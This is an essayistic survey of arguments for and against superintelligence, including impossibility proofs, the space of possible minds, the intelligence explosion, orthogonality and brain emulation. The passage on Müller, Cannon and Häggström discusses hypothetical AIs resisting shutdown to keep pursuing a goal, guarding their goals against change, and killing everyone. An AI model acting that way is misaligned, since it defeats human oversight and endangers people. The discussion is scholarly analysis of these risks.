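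For superintelligence to arrive by 2100, machines would need a faster way to acquire a body and a culture, or these would have to matter little. Culture is the easier of the two, because language models learn a great deal about manners, jokes, laws and grudges from their training text without having lived among people. A text-only system has no body, but we can test what it lacks as a result. If it does well at law and physics, those subjects don't require a body, however people learn them, though it might still be very bad at judging whether a chair is comfortable.

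### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have made a more ambitious argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, maintain that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". The book is a second edition with the same core argument as the first:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate in software the system that produces it in people.
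2. That system is a complex system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that would let a computer emulate it.
4. So AGI is impossible, and superintelligence is too.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems. Clockwork is a logic system. An engineer can consider it apart from its surroundings and write equations that predict its motion almost exactly. The weather, the economy and most of what goes on in a living body are complex systems. Their behaviour can depend on the distant past as well as the present, and averaging over them loses information needed to predict them. A neural network learns statistically from samples, so it does best when new cases resemble old ones. But complex systems keep producing new behaviour, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no set of samples will be adequate.

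Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of the first edition, gives an example that supports their case. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections, but in 2023 they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. The reviewer was still unconvinced. It is an open question whether any mathematics could fully model complex systems. The brain also does many things besides thinking, so nobody knows how much of it one would need to emulate.

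The most detailed reply is by Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in the third premise: that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems, or that no *possible* mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning and say it is the one they intend. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing assumed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction, but Rapaport finds no similar derivation in their book. He instead finds many statements that existing methods fail, and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who had ruled out the revolution in mathematics that success would require. He suggests that people might have said the same about physics before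 Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems, cited by Landgrebe and Smith themselves, that describes such systems as algorithmic.

In Rapaport's view, the closest Landgrebe and Smith come to a proof is their claim that any approximation of a complex system will drift away from the real one exponentially fast. Something like this happens to weather forecasts, and it matters there because forecasters want to predict the weather at a particular place and time. A builder of AGI doesn't need to predict what any particular person will think. Rapaport asks whose brain the emulation is supposed to match. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it. Engineers can also build things that they can't fully analyse, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves give steam engines and computers as examples.

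The question of human-likeness arises at the first premise. Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as AI at least as intelligent as people or about as good at coping with the world, which sets a level of ability without mentioning brains. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way. He thinks simulation is enough for many if not most AI researchers, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Insisting on emulation, he says, is like insisting that the only way to the moon is by ladder and then pointing out that no ladder is long enough. A superintelligence doesn't even have to simulate people, since its outputs need to be better than theirs rather than identical.

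Landgrebe and Smith also argue that any AI, whether or not it copied a brain, would have to deal with complex systems such as storms, markets and crowds that it couldn't model exactly. They say that inexact predictions aren't good enough for a machine that takes over complex tasks from people, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. But people have never been that reliable. A car that had half as many serious accidents as human drivers would drive better than we do, even if nobody could prove that it would never crash. Rapaport adds that every useful model leaves out most of the world, because a mind that tried to take everything into account would never act.

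We can check their claims about language against what has happened since the first edition. They treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In the first edition they thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data a network would need to reply appropriately in any conversation, and they gave failing to understand a pun as an example of what goes wrong. Language models now keep up long conversations on almost any subject and can usually explain a pun. The second edition still has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. They could defend this claim by defining "mastery" more strictly, but if a machine can write, translate and argue as well as people do without mastering language in that stricter sense, then AGI doesn't require that kind of mastery.

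### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

A real impossibility proof would be much harder to answer, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have one. They are willing to grant that human thought is a form of computation, so that a computer could in principle do it. What they claim to prove is that *making* such a system by machine learning is intractable. An intractable problem is one where the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever supply them, except in very small cases. (Like most results of this kind, theirs takes for granted some standard but unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.)

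They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

- She can draw as many samples as she has time for. Each pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it.
- From these she must produce a program, A, that is no longer than some fixed limit.
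- Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Someone who picked a behaviour at random would get a human-like one with probability |B(s)|/|B|.
- Her program has to do slightly better than that. The probability that A(s) is in B(s) must be at least |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n), where *n* measures the size of the situations. The margin ε(n) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

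This is a very low bar. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time could pass. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

The proof shows that if Ingenia could do this quickly, she could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, you receive samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, and you are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. She gives it the samples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. She runs it several times, tests each resulting program on fresh samples, and keeps the best. If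 that program beats chance, she answers "perfect", and otherwise she answers "chance". She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI people make in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error at the point where Ingenia puts the Perfect-vs-Chance samples into her learning method. Those samples can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, even one unrelated to people. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, so it might fail on these samples. She then couldn't use it to solve the hard problem, and there would be no contradiction. The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means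 learning from arbitrary data, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and still impossible to learn efficiently from examples. One such function is a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Human behaviour has far more structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

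Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would now establish that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. One could "prove" in the same way that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

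Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be harder than Ingenia's, because she has better data than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that her better data makes her task easier, but requiring her method to work on arbitrary data may make it harder. So we can't infer from her task how hard the real one must be.

Someone might try to build a better proof on the claim that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour contains examples of every kind of difficulty. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. People have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, learning becomes easier. If the data leave it out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting coded messages without ever seeing the key. A new proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in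 tendency to look for some patterns before others. Networks designed for images, for example, learn photographs easily because the design suits them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and he accepts that nobody may ever find the right bias for it. But children are some evidence that such a bias exists, because they learn to behave like people from a few years of examples, with a brain that evolved over a very long time.

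Even if the proof were correct, it would be about human-likeness. Ingenia's program fails whenever it does something no person would do, even if what it does is better. A chess program that beats every grandmaster, partly by playing moves none of them would consider, does badly by this standard. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human(-like or -level)" cognition as one target, but their formal condition covers only human-like cognition. They also predict that AI systems will look less like us the more rigorously we test them, which could be true of a superintelligence. Their main target is the claim that AGI is inevitable, which is much stronger than the claim that superintelligence is plausible.

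### Žalec's two conclusions

Žalec thinks that neither human-like AI nor superintelligence is likely. He uses "human-like AI" to mean AI that could do everything human intelligence can, so his term is close to "human-level". His argument against human-like AI comes from Erik Larson, who says in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machines lack generality, intuition, common sense and abduction.

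Abduction is reasoning from a fact to what would explain it. The lawn is wet, rain would have made it wet, so perhaps it rained. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since someone may have left a sprinkler on, but doctors and detectives couldn't work without such guesses. Larson says that machine learning offers only induction, which is generalising from past cases, and he illustrates the danger with a well-known story about a turkey. The farmer feeds it at nine every morning, in all weathers, and it concludes that he always will. On Christmas Eve he cuts its throat. As for generality, Larson argues that a system learns one task well only if its designers bias it towards that task, which makes it worse at others. Facebook's face-recognition system, for example, can't work out your taxes. People use intuition to choose which problems to work on, and Larson says that machines have to get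 their problems from us.

A superintelligence would certainly need generality and common sense, so the weak point in the argument is the claim that machines can't have them. Žalec supports this claim mainly by arguing that nobody has a scientific idea of how to engineer such abilities. This is Rapaport's first kind of "cannot", and it matters less than it seems to, because developers can train a network to learn a skill without knowing how to describe that skill. Žalec was writing in 2024, and a single language model can now help with a tax return, describe a photograph and suggest what disease would explain a list of symptoms. It may not reach the diagnosis as a doctor would, but for the patient, the accuracy of the diagnosis matters more than the method.

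He bases his conclusion about superintelligence on a separate argument, from a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular way of life, and that what it achieves depends on its surroundings. As evidence, he said that children who grow up among animals never fully catch up with other people, and that most people with very high IQs lead ordinary lives. He also argued that much of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in our civilisation. In his view, progress comes from civilisation as a whole, and is steady rather than explosive because problems get harder as knowledge grows. By the measures Chollet used, physics advanced no faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, although its tools had improved enormously.

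Žalec also says that superintelligence is unlikely if human-like AI is impossible. That is reasonable given his broad definition of "human-like", since a machine that couldn't do what people do would hardly surpass them at it. But he accepts that deep-learning systems are already intelligent in a way that isn't human. To rule out a superintelligence of that sort, he has to rely on Chollet, whose argument is about the speed of progress. More than seventy years of steady progress could still take machines far past us without an intelligence explosion. Engineers can also choose a machine's surroundings and give it most of what civilisation has written down, which helps if surroundings matter as much as Chollet says.

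Žalec asks why a human-level machine should turn itself into a superintelligence when people have had human-level intelligence for a very long time and have not done so. One difference is that programmers can copy a program, or change part of it to see whether it works better, while people can't do either with their own brains.

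## The view that superintelligence need not resemble a human mind

According to the objections so far, a superintelligence would need something people have, such as understanding or a body. Other writers think ours is only one of many ways to be intelligent. If so, a machine could surpass us without being conscious, having a childhood or working anything like a brain.

### The space of possible minds

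Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, already allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person. He noticed that his imitation game, now called the Turing test, is unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a person and still do something that deserves to be called thinking, so failing the test proves little. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but said that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway, since passing would still count in its favour.

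In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that instantly gave the right answer would lose the game by revealing that it wasn't human. A superintelligence would have to hide far more of its ability to pass as human.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave the wider idea its usual name in a 1984 article, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) explains that the space includes the minds that have evolved on earth, any that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman urges researchers to study many kinds of minds, and the requirements each kind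 meets, instead of only adult human minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and infers that there are infinitely many.

Features that always occur together in people might occur separately in other kinds of minds. In his talk, published on the website Edge, Shanahan said he tends to think that general intelligence doesn't require consciousness. He added that consciousness may have several aspects, and that a machine could have some without the rest.

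Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, drew a map of possible minds on which all human beings fit into "a tiny little dot". Around the dot he put minds that may be much cleverer than us but are still people in some sense, then whatever such people might grow into, and then everything else. He thinks it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they were one kind of thing, because two AIs might have less in common with each other than you have with a petunia. A trillion bits can specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, and a claim about all minds is false if even one of them is an exception.

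That makes requirement claims harder to defend, because they are about every possible superintelligence. But the number of cases doesn't refute a general claim that has a good reason behind it, just as the infinite number of possible triangles doesn't refute the claim that they all have three sides.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a similar point about how alike people are. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but if you saw their brains side by side, you might not be able to tell which was whose. An intelligent alien would differ from both of them much more, though it would have evolved too, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these, and its only final goal (the thing it wants for its own sake) might be to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom thought it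 would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human values.

All this shows that inhuman minds are possible, but engineers will build only the minds that their methods lead to, and these may all resemble one another, and perhaps us. Highly capable minds may also be less varied than minds in general. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, calls it plausible, without claiming to have shown it, that open-ended invention requires a great many processes that run at once, compete and combine, as they do in the brain. If so, every superintelligence would share some of our organisation, whatever it was made of.

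### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

It is hard to imagine an unfamiliar mind without falling back on a familiar one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against two ways of doing this in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first, anthropomorphism, is thinking of an AI as if it were human. For example, someone might expect AIs to resent working without pay and take revenge, but a machine could be highly intelligent without whatever makes human brains vengeful.

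Mechanomorphism is thinking of an AI as a "mere machine", like a runaway lawnmower. Somebody who thinks this way might expect an AI to destroy us by carrying out an instruction without realising that we meant something else. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that superintelligence would probably destroy us, but they reject this argument because a machine good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what we meant. They worry that it wouldn't care.

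Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Garry Kasparov, who in 1989 called it ridiculous that a computer might become world chess champion, because he thought intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996, Deep Blue offered him a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that no computer could see the long-term effects of damaging an opponent's pawn structure. They think he had pictured a machine as a human player without the inspiration. Deep Blue did lack his intuition, but it searched so many positions that its moves reflected those effects anyway.

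Kasparov was partly right, as they acknowledge. The best chess programs now combine search with neural networks that evaluate a position without looking ahead, and they are much stronger than Deep Blue. A substitute for intuition is therefore useful in chess, even though Deep Blue beat the world champion without one.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace both errors to the belief that if a mind works at all, it must work like a human one. Some objections to superintelligence seem to rest on little more than that belief. Others rest on a further reason, such as Vinding's claim that a mind without experience would make bad judgments about suffering, and calling these objections mechanomorphic doesn't address that reason.

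### A mind without a self

Shanahan complains that fictional superintelligences are nearly always either benevolent or psychopathic, and that both types are modelled on us. He tries to describe a superintelligence that isn't modelled on humans. He borrows Chalmers's term AI+ but restricts it to minds that couldn't result just from making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Such a mind would have to be free of some limitation in human thinking, and he suggests that this limitation is our conviction that each of us is a separate self, cut off from the outside world.

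Any creature that investigates the world has to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Once it can do that, it can wonder whether everything it perceives is an illusion. Descartes wondered this and decided he could at least be sure he existed, since he was thinking. Shanahan believes this notion of a self lies behind both our fear of death and our unresolved arguments about consciousness. He thinks we are stuck with it because our brains evolved to keep one body and its offspring alive.

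To imagine a mind without it, he adapts an idea from the philosopher John Campbell. Suppose there were creatures that regularly split in two and merged with each other, passing on their memories each time, with enough time in between to finish a train of thought. They could do science together and doubt as Descartes did. But "I" would mean very little to them, and they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than "I think". Programmers could create such creatures more easily than evolution could, because memories are easier to copy, divide and join in software. Bostrom similarly thinks a population of advanced programs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons, and that such a program might care little about preserving any particular copy of itself.

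A mind of this sort might have no wish to improve itself or produce a successor. Shanahan points out that if it were the only possible kind of AI+, the intelligence explosion would stop before reaching Chalmers's AI++. He doesn't offer this as a prediction, and it is a weak reason to doubt superintelligence. He grants that machines might go through the whole explosion first and lose their selves afterwards. An AI+ with no ambitions might also design a better machine because somebody asked it to.

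### Architecture, bodies and autonomy

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that existing language models have general intelligence. Their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is the one Maudlin attacked with his look-up table. Much of their case consists of identifying things that general intelligence doesn't require. Erika Johnson, in an article for their university, lists these as perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike cognitive architecture and superhuman ability.

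Chen and colleagues require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is roughly what is needed to pass the Turing test, and Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues credited the best models with reaching the lower two tiers.

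They argue that intelligence does not require a body. We would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They attribute the demand for a body to "an anthropocentric bias" that people apply only to AI. They also argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. If the oracle at Delphi answered accurately, but only when asked, they say it would be intelligent even though it never set itself a goal.

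Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Story counts controlling one's movements among our core cognitive abilities, and the alien on the radio may lack that ability. The alien could then be very intelligent without being an AGI by their definition. Because they define AGI by human abilities, they can hardly call it bias to require one of them.

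They could reply that moving about isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" lets them leave it out. Turing gave the first reply when he praised his test for separating physical from intellectual capacities. He didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But removing an appendix takes a good deal of thought as well as steady hands, so it isn't obvious whether it counts as a cognitive task. Story's charge succeeds against the accusation of bias, but it doesn't show that a system without a body must be bad at anything except moving.

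Will Conner, another commenter, thought the accusation was misplaced because no serious expert demands a *human* body. In his account, the requirement is that a generally intelligent system must act on its surroundings, receive feedback and adapt. Hawking had a body and did all of this. This is a better argument for requiring a body, but a program can get feedback without one, by writing code, running it and reading the error message.

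Conner also suggested that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them, which the oracle doesn't do. Any machine that handles a long project does have to set itself intermediate goals, such as finding a missing file, and coding agents already do this. But if Conner means that a machine must also choose its ultimate goals, it is less clear that a superintelligence would need that ability.

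Vannacci (2026) raises a different complaint in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people really are. He says we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without assuming they are intelligent. In his view, to establish AGI one would have to show that this mechanism can't fully explain what the system does.

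No machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism accounts for everything it does. People might also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. And "it predicts text" describes what developers trained the model to do but doesn't explain how the model does it. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

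Kenny Easwaran, also on Daily Nous, questioned Chen and colleagues' more basic assumption that humans have general intelligence. Turing showed that one computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have said anything similar about intelligence. If general intelligence does not exist, it seems to make little sense to predict that machines will have far more of it than we do.

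Chalmers offers a version of his argument that avoids this problem by using only specific abilities that we can compare between systems. It needs three things:

1. There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. This means that a system with more G is better, in at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G.
2. We can create a system with more G than we have.
3. There is some capacity H that we care about, and a large enough increase in G will always bring some increase in H.

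G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. Chalmers concludes that G will explode, and H with it, unless something such as a war or a ban intervenes.

To see why, let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) the most G that x could give to a system it creates. Call ourselves AI₀ and the best system we can create AI₁, and let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). The second premise implies that δ is greater than 1. The first implies that AI₁ is at least δ times as good as we are at creating systems with G, so G′(AI₁) ≥ δG′(AI₀). G′(AI₀) equals G(AI₁) because AI₁ is the best system we can create, so AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each of its successors, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

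A hundredfold increase takes log(100)/log(δ) generations, rounded up. That is 49 generations if each improves on the last by 10%, and 12 if each improves by 50%. H may grow more slowly than G. Chalmers considers a case where H grows a hundredfold only once G has grown a thousandfold, which would take 73 generations at 10% or 18 at 50%. If each generation took one year, 49 generations would fit into this century only if the first began by about 2051, and 12 only if the first began by about 2088.

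The argument does not require G or H to work as they do in people. A machine could write programs by a method no human would recognise and still set off the explosion. These calculations assume the ratio stays the same from one generation to the next, but diminishing returns could prevent that. They also assume a scale on which "10% better at programming" means something. Chalmers admits that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and the same is true of measures of programming ability.

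The third premise deserves the most suspicion if machines are unlike us. People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers grants that this needn't hold for artificial systems. Runaway growth in programming ability might improve physics but not diplomacy. He replies that G need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. A brilliant programmer with no talent for diplomacy might still write a program that was good at it. This helps, but the conclusion is still weaker than the original one. The argument establishes superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only if it works for nearly every H, and Chalmers says only that he suspects enough capacities will grow to make the explosion interesting.

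### Whether a superintelligence must reason about its ends

What goals such machines would have is a separate question. Chalmers assumes for convenience that they would have goals, but concedes that even this may be anthropomorphic. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, defends a narrower version, arguing among other things that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals.

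Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for fearing superintelligence combines this thesis with a different notion of intelligence. They set the argument out as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

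They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first is about a greater degree of the general intelligence people have. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal without questioning the goal. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone raised to count grains of sand might one day ask why she was doing it, and a mind far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

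If intelligence is instrumental in both premises, the first premise is harder to defend. A superhuman Go program is harmless because it processes only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as people's ability to switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general would not also question the war itself.

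Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. They don't expect it to think that some things are more important than winning. The line between these thoughts looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since it would otherwise lack an ability that people have, but he thinks it would rarely change them. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is how many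 paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more.

He allows for odd exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might capture the paperclip maker, promise to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if its captive switched to valuing ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find if its captive refused. The paperclip maker would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

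Häggström argues that the question of which thoughts the Go program could have is ambiguous. The program could certainly *consider* whether killing everyone is bad. Whether it would *conclude* that killing everyone is bad depends on whether this is true, because intelligence also involves not believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, provided the number of wins stays the same.

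Most people would object that "bad" doesn't mean that. Häggström takes the objection seriously, but he thinks morality would restrain the machine only if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He doubts that all three hold. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal.

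Häggström's argument depends more than he allows on the agent having one definite goal, which it can use to judge all the others. Most people have no such goal, and Häggström attributes our changes of heart to confusion about what we want. A machine that acquired its goals through training might be just as confused, and might then revise them much as we do. He is more persuasive about what "intelligence" means. A Go program that protected its power supply would be planning well, even if it had no doubts about Go.

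Ethics is one of the domains of interest in Bostrom's definition, so a superintelligence would have to be able to reason about ends at least as well as people can. But it wouldn't have to be motivated by its conclusions. A historian can explain why honour obliged two noblemen to fight a duel without feeling any obligation to fight one herself.

Müller and Cannon give no reason to think superintelligence is less likely. They call it a realistic prospect, and they don't claim that machines can't reflect on their goals. If they are right, a superintelligence would resemble humans in one more way, which might make it safer. But they concede that it might also reflect on ethics and decide that the best outcome is a world without humans.

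## The view that superintelligence would be human-like

There are three reasons to expect the minds that engineers build to resemble ours. Engineers might copy a human brain. They might keep training machines on human writing, as they do now. And any machine that learned enough about the world might arrive at concepts like ours, because it would be learning about the same world. A copied brain would be like us in nearly every way, but a machine that shared our concepts might have nothing else in common with us.

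### Copying a brain

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gives his argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because intelligence may have evolved here only by extraordinary luck. The main argument, as Chalmers set it out in 2010, is about emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine within centuries.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

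Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways, as every organ other than the brain seems to be. He supports the second premise by saying that a machine consists of physical processes, which computers can simulate as closely as we like. The third premise is almost true by definition, since a program that didn't behave roughly as people do wouldn't count as an emulation of a brain. Someone could still reject the first premise by claiming that something non-physical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that machines couldn't reproduce.

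The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a mind better than ours without a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that engineers could copy a brain by brute force, then work out how it thinks by experimenting on the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same assumption in their technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In their view, engineers need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they don't need to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is.

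Like Rapaport, Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the inner causes as well as the outward results. Emulating a brain takes three abilities:

- **Scanning.** Someone has to preserve a brain, slice it and image all of it, finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres.
- **Interpretation.** Software has to turn the images into a model, by tracing each cell, finding the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimating how each part behaves.
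- **Simulation.** A computer has to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings for it to act in.

The main uncertainty is how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions within molecules. Modeling the brain at a coarser level takes less computing power but requires more understanding of how the brain works. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels four to six, which range from the firing of individual neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

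Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop making a difference. Computers have this property, since you can copy what a chip does to its ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents. Turbulent water lacks it, and nobody yet knows which of the two a brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

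They don't require the copy to match the original's every thought, because brains are noisy. An emulation with errors smaller than that noise would behave as the original might have on another day. This helps answer Landgrebe and Smith's objection that any model of a complex system drifts away from the system itself.

### The state of brain emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Still, the cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first map of the roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026, scientists published a map of 166,000 neurons in the male fruit fly's central nervous system (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls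 it the largest brain map to date.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each a map would cost more than $8 trillion. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human checking another $7–21 billion. Better software has since reduced the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for small volumes.

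Mapping a brain's wiring may be easier than working out how its neurons behave. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but researchers need recordings from living brains to learn how each one responds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every spike from over 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the roundworm. In mammals, physical limits on recording will probably rule this out for the foreseeable future. Researchers would then have to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, and they don't yet know how.

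Two announcements in March 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a brain emulation has succeeded. Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly's body. Its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress. Two weeks after the announcement, another team showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also make a virtual fly walk, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

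Emulating the brain alone may not be enough either. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of how the fly's nervous system interacts with its body. The map suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that emulating a brain and some parts of the body would be enough.

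In November 2026, a Stanford initiative set out to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility. A model that only learned to reproduce the recordings would not be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now see a true human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

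### Why a better copy is no more intelligent

Suppose engineers emulate an accountant. If the emulation is crude, making it more accurate will make it better at accountancy, but only until it is as good as she is. After that, more accuracy just makes it more like her. Chalmers therefore says that emulation is not clearly an extendible method. It would get us to human-level AI, but we would need some other method to go further.

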